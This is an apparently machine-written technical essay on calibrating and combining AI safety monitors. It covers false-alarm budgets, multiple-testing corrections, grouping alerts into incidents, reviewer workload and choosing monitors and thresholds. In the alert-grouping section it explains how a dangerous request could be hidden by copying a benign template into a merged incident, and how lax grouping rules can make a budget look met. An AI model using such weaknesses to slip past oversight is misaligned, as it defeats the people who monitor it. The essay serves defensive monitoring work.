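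Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to language model monitors in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. Their monitor, called CRC when it uses the conformal rule, checks a safety score after each step of a reply and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. They count an alarm at any step of a safe reply as a false alarm, so the calibration already accounts for repeated checks. They compared the monitor with e-valuator, a more complex system that uses the whole history of scores.

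In tests on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations, the conformal version kept the average false-alarm rate within the chosen limit. It caught more than the version with an upper bound, as expected from its smaller margin. Both usually raised alarms earlier than e-valuator. How much they caught depended heavily on the quality of the score. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* (2026), a summary on DeepLearning.AI's site, the conformal monitor detected about 99.5% of harmful outputs on one dataset and 32% on another, at the same 20% false-alarm limit. The model that supplied the scores for the first dataset had been trained for it.

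A live service would need a limit far below 20%. Schirmer and colleagues calibrated one monitor at a time, but their method extends easily to a group because the developer can treat the smallest tail rank in the group as the score of a single monitor. For the formal guarantee to hold, the developer should fix the tail ranks on one part of the harmless traffic and set the cutoff on another.

Angelopoulos and colleagues require that moving the cutoff in one direction never increases the error, and show that the guarantee can fail completely otherwise. A single cutoff shared by all the monitors meets this requirement on logged scores, since loosening it can add flagged exchanges but never remove any. Searching over thousands of threshold combinations does not meet the requirement. The combination that seems to catch the most within the budget will often have had a low false-alarm rate by luck,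 so its rate needs to be measured again on fresh data.

The same paper shows how to meet several limits at once by calibrating a cutoff for each and using the strictest. For example, a developer could allow 1% false alarms overall but no more than 3% on medical questions. Separate limits are useful because a low overall rate can hide a high rate in one group. In Gao's test with planted instructions, a text-based monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging program Slack. That difference is based on only two false alarms, though, so each group needs enough harmless traffic to measure its rate reliably.

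None of these guarantees covers a change in the traffic. Suppose the combined rate is 1%, and then 1% of the traffic becomes a new kind of harmless exchange that the monitors always flag. The rate rises to 1.99%, however large the reference set was. If the developer knows how the mix of traffic has changed, it can weight the old exchanges to match, as Angelopoulos and colleagues describe, but it can't do this for a kind of exchange that the reference set lacks. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) develops a version for data that are not interchangeable, but it also needs some relevant past data.

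### Methods that work under any overlap

Some rules keep the combined rate within the budget without measuring the overlap. They differ in how they treat agreement between monitors. The table gives the tail rank at which each rule flags an exchange, for ten monitors and a 1% budget.

| Rule | Rank needed if only one monitor reacts | Rank needed if all ten react equally | What it assumes about overlap |
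| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonferroni | 0.1% | 0.1% | Nothing |
| Holm | 0.1% | 0.1% | Nothing |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 0.034% | 0.34% | Nothing |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.1% | 1% | Independence or a form of positive dependence |
| Joint calibration, if shared alarms grow in proportion | 0.36% | 0.36% | Same as in the reference set |

Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with a tenth of the budget, the next with a ninth, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. Scientists often prefer it to Bonferroni because it can confirm more findings with the same error guarantee. For a developer, however, it flags exactly the same exchanges as Bonferroni, because an exchange must pass Bonferroni's test before the looser limits apply. Holm's method only adds further alerts to some of those exchanges.

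The Benjamini–Hochberg method also sorts the p-values, but it compares the *k*th smallest of ten with *k* tenths of the budget and accepts the largest *k* that passes. Two monitors that both rank an exchange within 0.2% are enough to flag it. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that the method is valid under a form of positive dependence, and that dividing the budget by a correction factor makes it valid under any dependence. The factor for ten tests is

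1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10 ≈ 2.93.

When only one monitor gives a suspicious score, this makes the rule about three times as strict as Bonferroni. The rule is looser only when at least three monitors give suspicious scores. It therefore works poorly for monitors that share triggers, because they also tend to raise false alarms together, and for specialized monitors, because only one of them may detect a given harm.

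Statisticians have recently improved on both methods. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025) reports a procedure that always finds everything the Benjamini–Yekutieli method finds and sometimes more. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (2026) does the same for the Benjamini–Hochberg method under positive dependence. However, *Anchored multiple testing* (2026) states that its own improvement still keeps the correction factor in the baseline.

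E-values are a simpler way to use agreement. An e-value is a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 on harmless exchanges. It can therefore reach 100 on at most 1% of them, since otherwise those exchanges alone would push the average above 1. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, point out that the average of several e-values is also an e-value, however they are correlated. They prove that averaging is essentially the only useful method that treats all the e-values alike and is valid under arbitrary dependence. Multiplying e-values is valid if they are independent, but it would count ten copies of one alarm as ten separate pieces of evidence.

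Suppose each of the ten monitors runs at a 0.1% false-alarm rate and has an e-value of 1,000 when it fires and 0 otherwise. One alert raises the average to 100, enough to flag the exchange, so this is the Bonferroni rule again. If each monitor instead runs at 0.2% and has an e-value of 500 when it fires, the average reaches 100 only if at least two fire. In general, a developer can run each monitor at *m* × 0.1% and flag an exchange when at least *m* of the ten fire, and the combined rate will stay within 1% however the false alarms overlap. The developer has to choose *m* in advance, because trying every *m* and flagging whenever one succeeds could push the combined rate above 1%.

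A monitor watching an agent may update its e-value after every step. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) warns against averaging each monitor's highest e-value so far, because this doesn't keep the chance of a false alarm within the limit.

### The share of alerts that are false

The Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli methods control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of findings that are false. This usually differs from the chance of raising any false alarm, but the two are equal on a single harmless exchange. Every alert on such an exchange is false, so the share is 100% if there are any alerts and 0% if there are none. Both methods can therefore limit the combined false-alarm rate.

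In the earlier base-rate example, where 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, monitors that stay within a 1% budget can still be wrong about more than 99% of the exchanges they flag over a day's traffic. Reducing that share to 50% would require a combined false-alarm rate of about 0.009%, and measuring a rate that low to within 5% of its value would require about 4.4 million harmless exchanges.

A developer could apply the Benjamini–Hochberg method to the day's million exchanges, with one p-value for each. The cutoff would loosen on days with many attacks and tighten on quiet ones. A guarantee that holds under any dependence between exchanges would need a correction factor of 14.4 instead of 2.93, because the factor grows with the number of tests. For blocked replies, a fixed limit on the combined false-alarm rate is easier to explain and check. The share of alerts that are false matters more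 to reviewers, who may stop reading carefully if nearly every case is harmless.

### Choosing between calibration and Bonferroni

If the ten monitors' shared alarms grow in proportion, joint calibration lets each monitor catch 16 more of every 100 harmful exchanges. The group also flags about 7,200 more harmless exchanges per million, which stays within the 1% budget. If the scores have a correlation of only 0.5, detection rises by three percentage points, which may not justify the extra data collection. The developer can tell which case applies from the measured cutoff before changing any live threshold.

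The main argument for Bonferroni is that it keeps the combined false-alarm rate within budget even if the overlap between monitors changes. If the developer instead runs all ten monitors at 0.36%, and retraining removes their overlap without changing their individual rates, the combined rate would rise to 3.6%. That is the worst case as long as the individual rates hold, so a developer can calculate it in advance by adding up those rates. If a temporary rate of 3.6% would be unacceptable, the developer should use a stricter cutoff than the calibration requires.

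Bonferroni allows for any dependence between monitors, but it doesn't protect against changes in traffic, because each monitor's threshold is set using a sample of harmless traffic. If a new product doubles every monitor's false-alarm rate, the combined rate under Bonferroni can double too. Bonferroni and joint calibration both need representative data, but joint calibration also needs all the monitors' scores on the same exchanges and a stable overlap between their false alarms.

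A developer can combine the two methods. If it adds an eleventh monitor that has no shared log with the others, it can calibrate the original ten to a combined 0.9% and allow the new one 0.1%. The total stays within 1% however much the new monitor's false alarms overlap with the others', and the original ten keep most of the benefit of being calibrated together. *ReAP* (2026), a system that warns of failures while a task is running, takes a less cautious approach. It calibrates a failure detector and a failure predictor separately at the same level and raises an alarm if either fires. The guaranteed limit on the combined false-alarm rate is then twice that level, so *ReAP* measures the actual rate on held-out data. A developer with very little shared traffic could start the same way if it could tolerate twice the individual rate.

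## Counting incidents instead of alerts

The combined false-alarm rate counts flagged exchanges, which is the right unit for limiting blocked replies but a poor guide to reviewers' workload. A reviewer who finds eight flagged exchanges from one pharmacy, all with the same harmless question, will probably handle them as one incident. To budget reviewers' time, a developer needs a rule for grouping alerts into incidents, and changing that rule can change the number of incidents as much as changing a threshold can.

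### Which unit matches which cost

| Unit | What the developer counts | Cost it tracks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | Every firing of every monitor | Reading time, if each alert opens its own case |
| Flagged exchange | Each exchange once, however many monitors fire | Interruptions to users, if one alert is enough to block a reply |
| Account-day | Each account with at least one flagged exchange that day | Number of customers affected, and the work of contacting them |
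| Incident | Each group of alerts with one underlying cause | Investigation time |

Computer security teams already work in incidents, which *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) describes as the units that analysts investigate and resolve. The paper cites an estimate that as many as 67% of incidents go unresolved, so grouping alerts doesn't guarantee that reviewers can keep up. *After the Breach* (2024) examined 11 systems for analyzing alerts and found that only one took the analyst's time into account.

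Reviewing repetitive alerts takes time and can also lead to mistakes. In a small user study in *Forecasting Attacker Actions using Alert-driven Attack Graphs* (2024), two analysts recalled missing details in critical alerts because of the alert volume and the repetitive work.

Most developers will need one limit on flagged exchanges, to protect users, and another on incidents, to manage reviewers' workload. Merging the pharmacy's eight exchanges into one incident saves a reviewer's time, but the pharmacy has still lost eight replies.

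### A grouping procedure

A developer can group alerts in three steps, starting with the one that needs the least judgment.

1. Merge all alerts on the same exchange.
2. Merge flagged exchanges from the same account that fall within a set time window.
3. Merge the resulting groups across accounts if they share a template or another known cause.

In the ten-monitor example, 800 of the 2,800 flagged exchanges set off all ten monitors and the other 2,000 set off one each. The later steps depend on who sent the exchanges, so suppose the following:

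- The 800 shared-trigger exchanges come from 100 accounts. Each sends four within an hour in the morning and four more six hours later. Eighty of these accounts use the same software vendor's template for questions about medicines.
- The other 2,000 come from 1,700 accounts. Of these, 1,400 send one each and 300 send two, six hours apart. For 400 of the accounts that send one, the cause is a monitor that misreads a common error message.

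| After merging by | One-hour window | Eight-hour window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (alerts) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Exchange | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Account and time window | 2,200 | 1,800 |
| Shared template or cause | 1,642 | 1,322 |

With the longer window, the developer reports 320 fewer incidents from the same monitors and traffic. The remaining incidents are nearly all single-monitor alarms. The shared trigger produced 80% of the alerts but, with the eight-hour window, only 21 of the 1,322 incidents: one for the template and one for each of the 20 accounts that don't use it.

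The developer also has to decide whether the window runs from the first alert or the latest one. With a 24-hour window that runs from the latest alert, an account that sets off a monitor every morning and evening stays in one incident indefinitely. If the window runs from the first alert, the same account produces a new incident about once a day. Such repetition is common in computer security. *SherAgent* (2026) examined 596 alerts and found that more than half were occurring for the first time, while a distinct portion recurred for more than seven days.

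The right time window depends on what links the alerts. *GraphWeaver* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes how Microsoft's Defender security product groups alerts that share any of 17 kinds of evidence. Two alerts can be at most 8 hours apart if they share an internet address, 24 hours if they share a user account, and 72 hours if they share an email campaign. Security researchers at Microsoft chose the initial limits, then adjusted them after studying the time gaps in accepted and rejected links. A developer could do the same by sampling pairs of alerts from the same account and having reviewers judge which pairs belong together.

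### Near matches and measured reductions

Templates seldom match word for word, because each customer fills in different details. In 2001, Valdes and Skinner, in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation*, proposed a way to group intrusion alerts that match closely but imperfectly. Their system compares a new alert with each existing group on features such as source, target and type of attack, and scores each feature from 0 to 1. The overall similarity is a weighted average,

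similarity = sum of (weight × feature similarity) / sum of weights.

The alert joins the most similar group if its weighted similarity score is above a set minimum, and otherwise starts a new group. The weights depend on the situation. For monitors, a developer looking for a shared template might give the text a weight of 1 and the account a weight of 0.2. Two exchanges from different accounts with 95% similar text would then score 0.95 / 1.2, or about 0.79. The developer can also set a minimum for an individual feature, so that a match on the account can't make up for unrelated text.

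Valdes and Skinner first merge repeated alerts from one sensor, then reports of the same event from different sensors, and finally the steps of a longer attack. Over three weeks of live traffic, their system reduced 4,439 alerts to 604 groups, a drop of 86%. In their summary, they report a smaller reduction of one-half to two-thirds for live traffic. In a simulated attack that lasted about 15 minutes, merging alerts from the same sensor reduced the total from more than 1,000 to about 60. Most of the original alerts came from one commercial sensor that flagged permitted file uploads, so a large reduction may mainly reflect one noisy detector.

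Grouping can also reveal attacks that look minor when each alert is reviewed separately. In the live data, someone probed 11 machines over six days, with only a few connection attempts on each. The system combined ten series of alerts into one report. With an eight-hour window, reviewers might have seen ten small, unrelated incidents.

Microsoft's figures are harder to compare because they don't give the overall reduction in cases. Freitas and Gharib report that *GraphWeaver* reduced the rate of incidents with only one alert by 7%, and that 99% of its links were correct.

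### Precision depends on the unit

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Suppose 1,000 exchanges each set off at least one monitor, and 100 of them are harmful. Precision by exchange is 10%, but precision by alert depends on how many monitors fire on harmful exchanges and how many fire on harmless ones.

| Alerts per exchange | True alerts | False alerts | Precision by alert |
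| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful 10, harmless 1 | 1,000 | 900 | 53% |
| Harmful 1, harmless 1 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Harmful 1, harmless 10 | 100 | 9,000 | 1.1% |

In the top row, more than half the alerts are correct, but a reviewer who opens each exchange once will find harm in only one of ten. In the bottom row, precision by alert is about nine times lower than precision by exchange.

Grouping exchanges into incidents can change precision again. Suppose the ten monitors also catch 90 harmful exchanges, and all ten fire on each. Precision is then 8.3% by alert and 3.1% by exchange. If nine accounts sent ten of the harmful exchanges each, nine of the 1,331 incidents are real, so precision by incident is 0.7%. If 90 unrelated accounts sent one each, 90 of 1,412 incidents are real, and precision is 6.4%.

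Geneticists have run into the same problem. *De novo detection of differentially bound regions for ChIP-seq data* (Lun and Smyth, 2014) is about finding stretches of DNA where a protein binds differently under two conditions. The software tests many small overlapping windows along the DNA, but researchers follow up whole regions. In one worked example, 18 adjacent windows form a real region and two others form a false one, so 10% of the windows are false but 50% of the regions are. *False discovery rate for scanning statistics* (Siegmund, Zhang and Yakir) likewise recommends counting neighboring findings as one discovery and calculating the share of these clusters that are false.

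Lun and Smyth propose combining the p-values within each region before limiting the share of false findings. On one dataset from mouse livers, this reduced the number of reported regions from 4,261 to 1,810. They allow any grouping rule that ignores the test results. For monitors, this means setting the groups before reviewers decide which alerts are false. Otherwise, reviewers could find 10 real incidents and 90 false ones, then merge the false ones into 10 because they look similar. Precision would rise from 10% to 50% without any change in the monitors.

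### From review minutes to an incident budget

To convert incidents into working time, the developer needs to estimate how many minutes each one takes. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of security teams, assumes 10 minutes for a low-severity alert and 30 for a medium one, with half of that time spent on analysis, 30% on documentation and 20% on the initial check. These are estimates based on experience, because the paper found no standard way to measure effort. A developer should time its own reviewers, including time spent writing up harmless cases.

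If each case takes 10 minutes and each reviewer spends 80% of an eight-hour shift (384 minutes) on cases, the ten monitors' false alarms would require the following staff.

| Unit that opens a case | Cases per day | Reviewers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 10,000 | 261 |
| Flagged exchange | 2,800 | 73 |
| Incident, one-hour window | 1,642 | 43 |
| Incident, eight-hour window | 1,322 | 35 |

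The difference is exaggerated, because a reviewer who has just read an exchange needs much less than ten minutes for the next alert on it. The incident with 80 accounts will also take longer than ten minutes, but with only two large incidents a day, even an extra hour for each would hardly change the total.

The developer can also work out its false-alarm budget from the staff it has. Twenty reviewers provide 7,680 minutes a day. If nine real incidents take two hours each, 6,600 minutes remain, enough for 660 false incidents at ten minutes each. That is half the current number, so if incidents fall in proportion to flagged exchanges, the monitors could flag only about 1,400 harmless exchanges a day, or 0.14%. Reviewer time would then limit flagging to a much lower rate than the 1% the developer accepts for users.

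If the developer instead loosened the thresholds to use the whole 1%, the monitors would flag 10,000 exchanges. At the same ratio of incidents to exchanges, these would produce about 4,700 incidents and require 123 reviewers. The developer could still do this if most alerts only block a reply, or if a second-stage filter such as Anthropic's removes most false positives before a person sees them.

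Reviewers need spare capacity to handle bursts. Suppose the 800 extra shared-trigger exchanges from the earlier news-story example each come from a different account and are in the user's own words. The first two grouping steps would leave them as 800 separate incidents, bringing the day's total to 2,122. Thirty-five reviewers working at the planned pace can handle 1,344 incidents a day, so 778 would be left over. They have time for only 22 extra incidents on an ordinary day, so clearing the backlog would take more than a month. If they temporarily worked at full capacity, they could handle 1,680 a day and clear it two days after the burst. If someone recognized the common cause and merged the 800 exchanges, the burst would add only one incident.

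When reviewers can't handle every incident, the order of the queue matters. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, cite earlier work in which large organizations saw up to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them. Their ranking system for Microsoft Defender gives less and less extra weight to repeated evidence. In a simple version of their formula, evidence that occurs *f* times has a weight of

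2*f* / (*f* + 1).

One occurrence has a weight of 1, ten have a weight of 1.8, and the weight never exceeds 2. This suits overlapping monitors, because ten alerts with the same trigger shouldn't give an incident ten times the priority. The system also gives more weight to rare evidence. Freitas and colleagues report that, across 1,000 customers, experts agreed with 92.8% of the incidents it placed in the top ten. This figure measures agreement about urgency, since the system doesn't judge whether an alert is false.

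### Limits on alarm floods in industrial plants

Operators of refineries and chemical plants have long had limits on the average number of alarms and the number in a burst. The main references are ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (ISA-18.2, 2016) and the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association's *Alarm Systems* (EEMUA Publication 191, fourth edition, 2024). Drawing on guidance from both organizations, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) describes an alarm flood as more alarms than an operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

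Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, compared alarm rates at 37 operator consoles with the limits in the 1999 edition of EEMUA's alarm guidelines. These allowed an average of less than one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation and no more than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. About a third of the consoles met the first limit. Only two came close to the second, and the data didn't show whether those two had experienced a serious upset. Twenty-four consoles had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms.

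A low average therefore does not protect operators from floods. ISA warns on its blog that reducing the average without controlling floods leaves operators without help when they most need it. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in 11 minutes, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Several operators had failed to notice that a vessel was filling with liquid.

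The limit of ten alarms in ten minutes has some basis in how fast people work. Reising and Montgomery describe a study of operators in simulator training, who needed about 49 seconds per alarm. If people should be busy no more than 80% of the time, that allows roughly one alarm a minute. According to the magazine Chemical Engineering, operators can sustain even this pace only for short periods and with simple alarms.

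Reviewers who need ten minutes per case can use the same kind of limit with a different number. Emerson, a maker of control systems, lists a typical target of having more than ten alarms in fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods, and recommends action above 5%. A developer could limit the share of hours in which more incidents arrive than the reviewers on duty can handle. Emerson also lists a target of at most about 5% of alarms coming from the ten most frequent sources. The ten monitors' shared trigger accounts for far more than that, so a plant engineer would probably fix it first.

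### Real cases hidden in noisy groups

Merging alerts saves time because reviewers don't read everything in a group, but that also means they can miss a real case. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) predicts that any grouping method will put some genuine alerts together with false ones. In the ten-monitor example, the 80 accounts with the shared template send 640 exchanges a day, which become one incident. If one customer adds a dangerous request to the template, a reviewer who reads a few typical exchanges and closes the incident will miss it. Someone who knew about the grouping could also copy the template to hide a dangerous request.

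Freitas and Gharib describe an extreme form, the "black hole" incident, in which unrelated alerts keep joining until they hide the important ones. Their system restricts noisy detectors to prevent this. A detector's alerts can be linked to those of other detectors only if it averages fewer than 20 alerts a day in an organization and less than 6% of the organization's total. Alerts from a noisier detector can still be linked to one another. Each of the ten monitors raises 1,000 alerts a day, so a limit of 20 would rule out every link between them, but the same principle applies. Alerts from a monitor that often misreads an error message can form a large incident of their own without absorbing another monitor's alert about malware.

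The merged incident should also keep the highest severity of any alert in it. Valdes and Skinner's system does this, and lists every original alert so the operator can examine each one. Averaging the severities would be dangerous, because one critical alert among 639 minor ones would barely affect the average.

Reviewers should also read a random sample from each large group. If 5% of the 640 exchanges are harmful, a sample of 20 has about a 65% chance of including at least one. If only one exchange is harmful, the chance is 3%. Random sampling can reveal a group with many harmful exchanges but will usually miss a single one. To find that one, the developer can remove the template text and run the monitors on what remains. Any exchange that still sets off a monitor should count as a separate incident.

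### Grouping rules that make a budget look met

If the developer's limit is 1,500 incidents a day, the ten monitors exceed it with a one-hour window (1,642 incidents) and meet it with an eight-hour window (1,322). A team under pressure could meet almost any limit by lengthening the window or accepting looser matches between templates. If it grouped all of a day's alerts together, it would report a single incident. If it also counted any incident containing a real alert as correct, one real alert would be enough for 100% precision.

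For years, researchers who test software for detecting anomalies in sensor data used a flawed scoring rule. A detector that flagged any moment within an anomalous stretch got credit for the whole stretch. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the rule raises the score for the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a test from Lyu's *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026), random guesses scored 0.89 under the rule.

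Replacement measures work better, but Lyu found that some fail when a researcher makes many attempts and reports only the best. On one measure, a single random attempt came within 10% of the best real detector's score on 11% of the datasets, and the best of 41 attempts did so on 98%. A developer makes a similar selection by trying several grouping rules and reporting the lowest incident count.

The developer should therefore choose the grouping rule before counting and publish it with the result. The published rule should state the time window, whether it runs from the first or the latest alert, how similar two templates must be to be grouped together, and how to classify incidents with both real and false alerts. Reporting alerts and flagged exchanges alongside incidents makes a loose rule easier to notice. If incidents fall by a third while flagged exchanges stay the same, either the false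 alarms have become more concentrated or someone has changed the grouping. The developer can check which by applying the old rule to the new alerts.

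## Dividing the budget by what each monitor adds

Joint calibration with a common cutoff gives every monitor the same false-alarm rate, regardless of how much harm each one catches. A developer usually wants to catch as many harmful exchanges as possible while keeping the combined false-alarm rate within budget. To do that, it needs to know what each monitor adds to the others.

A monitor's *marginal detection value* is the share of harmful exchanges that it alone catches among the active monitors, compared with the false alarms it adds. To calculate it, the developer needs every monitor's scores on both a set of harmful exchanges and the benign reference set.

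### Three monitors and a 0.8% budget

Suppose a developer has a false-alarm budget of 0.8% and three monitors, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. A catches 70% of harmful exchanges, B catches 68% and C catches 30%. If the developer gives each monitor a separate budget and adds these up, it can use two monitors, and A and B seem the obvious choice.

Monitors A and B mostly catch the same harm and raise the same false alarms. B adds only 3 points of detection to A, and 0.1 percentage points of false alarms. C adds 15 points of detection and 0.4 percentage points of false alarms.

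| Monitors | Sum of separate rates | Combined false-alarm rate | Harmful exchanges caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.4% | 0.4% | 70% |
| A and B | 0.8% | 0.5% | 73% |
| A and C | 0.8% | 0.8% | 85% |
| B and C | 0.8% | 0.8% | 82% |
| All three | 1.2% | 0.9% | 86% |

The last two rows assume that B and C never raise the same false alarm, and that C catches two of the three points that B adds to A. Pairing A with C catches 12 points more than pairing A with B, but uses the whole budget instead of five-eighths.

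In this case, the developer would make the right choice even if it added up the monitors' false-alarm rates, as long as it counted each harmful exchange only once. Counting false alarms correctly matters more once the developer has chosen A and B, because the developer learns that 0.3 percentage points of the budget are left.

A monitor's value also depends on which others are running. A is worth 70 points on its own but adds only 5 when B is already running, and B adds only 3 when A is. Each looks dispensable while both are running, but a developer that switched off both would lose 73 points. It should remove one monitor at a time and recalculate the others' values after each removal.

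### Choosing monitors and thresholds step by step

Loosening a threshold increases both detection and false alarms, just as adding a monitor does, so the developer can choose thresholds and monitors in the same procedure.

1. Pick a few candidate thresholds for each monitor, such as those at which it fires on 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6% of harmless exchanges.
2. Start with every monitor off. The possible moves are to switch a monitor on at one of its thresholds or to loosen one that is already on.
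3. For each move, count the harmful exchanges the group would newly catch and the harmless ones it would newly flag.
4. Among the moves that fit in the remaining budget, make the one that adds the most detection per new false alarm. Then recalculate the rest.
5. Stop when no move that adds detection fits.
6. Repeat the procedure with each monitor in turn as the compulsory first choice, and keep the best result.
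7. Measure the chosen settings on fresh exchanges.

Suppose the procedure has reached A at 0.4%. The table shows some of the possible next moves, and what they add after C has joined at a strict threshold.

| Move | Adds to A alone | Points per 0.1% | Adds to A and C at 0.2% | Points per 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch on C at 0.2% | 12 points, 0.2% | 6.0 | (already on) | |
| Run C at 0.4% | 15 points, 0.4% | 3.75 | 3 points, 0.2% | 1.5 |
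| Switch on B at 0.4% | 3 points, 0.1% | 3.0 | 1 point, 0.1% | 1.0 |
| Loosen A to 0.6% | 4 points, 0.2% | 2.0 | 4 points, 0.2% | 2.0 |

The developer switches on C at 0.2% and then loosens A to 0.6%, which uses up the budget. The group catches 86% of harmful exchanges, one percentage point more than with both monitors at 0.4%. C already adds most of what it can at 0.2%, so the rest of the budget is more useful on A.

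Step 6 is needed because a wrong first choice can lead to a worse final set. At the original thresholds of 0.4%, a few lucky catches in the test set could put B slightly ahead of A, so the procedure would start with B. A would then add 5 points to the catch rate and 0.1 points to the false-alarm rate, while C would add 14 and 0.4. A has the better ratio, so the procedure would add it next. C would no longer fit the budget, because it would bring the combined false-alarm rate to 0.9%. A small measurement error would therefore leave the procedure with A and B at 73%, 12 points below the best pair.

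### Why greedy selection has no guarantee here

Computer scientists call such a procedure *greedy* because it makes the best choice at each step and never undoes a choice. Srivastava and Teng (2026), in *Submodular Maximization under Supermodular Constraint*, cite the classic guarantee that greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible value if the only limit is on the number of items. The guarantee requires diminishing returns, which detection has because a monitor never adds more to a group after the group has grown.

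If items have different costs that add up, choosing by gain per unit of cost can do arbitrarily badly, because a low-cost item may use budget that a valuable one needed. *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β* (Baliga, Xie and Byju, 2026) proves that taking the better of the greedy result and the best single item guarantees about 43% of the best possible value. If the item with the highest gain per unit of cost doesn't fit, the procedure should skip it and try the next, since stopping there lowers the guarantee to about 36%. The worst case needs an item that costs at least about 44% of the budget. Each of the three monitors costs half the budget, so small threshold steps are safer than whole monitors. If no item costs more than a tenth of the budget, greedy selection alone guarantees 59%.

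These guarantees don't hold when false alarms overlap. The proofs assume that at least one item in the best group offers at least the group's average gain per unit of budget. That is true when a group uses as much budget as its items would use separately, but monitors with overlapping false alarms can use much less together than the sum of what each uses alone.

Suppose ten monitors each catch a different 8% of harmful exchanges. All ten also fire on the same harmless template, which makes up 0.8% of harmless traffic, and on no other harmless traffic. Together they catch 80% of harmful exchanges at a combined false-alarm rate of 0.8%. An eleventh monitor catches 9% at a rate of 0.4%. Greedy selection takes the eleventh first because it catches more per false alarm, and then none of the ten fits in the remaining budget. The selection therefore catches 9% instead of 80%, and comparing it with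 the best single monitor doesn't improve it. Step 6 does, because once any of the ten is on, the other nine add no false alarms.

Iyer and Bilmes (2013), in *Submodular Optimization with Submodular Cover and Submodular Knapsack Constraints*, studied selection problems in which gains and costs both overlap. They show that choosing the item with the largest gain that fits the budget may guarantee only 1/*n* of the best result for *n* items, or a tenth for ten monitors. They do not analyze a rule that weighs gain against cost, but they prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best result for every problem of this kind.

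One of their remedies replaces the overlapping cost with an additive estimate that is never too low. It solves the easier problem that results, updates the estimate around the solution and repeats. For monitors, the first estimate is the sum of the individual false-alarm rates, so the developer starts from the same cautious total as a Bonferroni split. Later rounds recover some of the budget lost to counting shared false alarms more than once.

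With ten monitors, a developer can avoid the problem by checking every combination of settings. If each monitor is either off or at one of four thresholds, there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, combinations, which is few enough for a computer to check. Choosing from so many combinations makes the final check on fresh data even more important.

### One decision from all the scores

So far, the group has flagged an exchange whenever any monitor's score passed its threshold. This rule ignores scores just below the thresholds, even though two of them may be a stronger sign of harm than one score just above.

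A developer can instead make a single decision from all the scores together, using the *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = probability of these scores on a harmful exchange / probability of these scores on a harmless exchange.

The rule flags the exchanges with the highest likelihood ratios until it has used the false-alarm budget. No other rule based on the same scores catches more harm at the same false-alarm rate, according to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents for classifiers.

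*Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar, 2007) applies this to monitors that only fire or stay silent. It calculates a ratio for each firing pattern and ranks the patterns by that ratio, without assuming anything about how the monitors depend on one another. The table applies the method to A, B and C at their original thresholds.

| Which monitors fire | Share of harmful exchanges | Share of harmless exchanges | Likelihood ratio |
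| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C and at least one other | 17% | none seen | very high |
| A and B | 51% | 0.3% | 170 |
| A only | 4% | 0.1% | 40 |
| C only | 13% | 0.4% | 32.5 |
| B only | 1% | 0.1% | 10 |
| None | 14% | 99.1% | 0.14 |

With a 0.8% budget, the developer can flag every pattern ranked at or above "C only". That catches 85%, the same as A and C catch as a pair. The ranking is more useful with a 0.3% budget, which is too small for any of the three monitors to run at its current threshold. Flagging the exchanges on which at least two monitors fire would still catch 68%.

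An extra alert can also be evidence against harm. In one example from Barreno and colleagues, cases that only the first classifier flags have a ratio of 3.75, while cases that both flag have a ratio of 3.25. Monitors that share a harmless trigger could behave the same way, because their agreement would often mean only that the trigger is present. A vote that gives every alert a positive weight can't account for this.

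The gain can be larger if the developer combines the monitors' scores instead of giving each monitor its own threshold. The table compares two separate thresholds with one threshold on the sum of the scores, at a combined false-alarm rate of 1%. Both monitors have the bell-shaped scores from the earlier detection examples, where harmful exchanges score three standard deviations higher on average than harmless ones. In this case, using one threshold on the sum is the likelihood-ratio rule.

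| Correlation between the two scores | Separate thresholds | One threshold on the sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 87% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |

Cunningham and colleagues use a similar sum in their final system, weighting a probe's score by 0.55 and a separate classifier's by 0.45. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, a probe combined with one classifier stopped more attacks than a combination of two classifiers. Rankings of the attempts were also less correlated between the probe and the classifier than between the two classifiers. They chose the weights on the same data they used for the comparison, which may slightly overstate the result, though equal weights did nearly as well. The correlations were measured on attacks, so they don't show how correlated the monitors' false alarms are.

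*Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (2025) uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to decide which of a model's outputs should receive a safety intervention. In a code review setting, this method more than doubled the share of misaligned outputs that received one, compared with a naive baseline.

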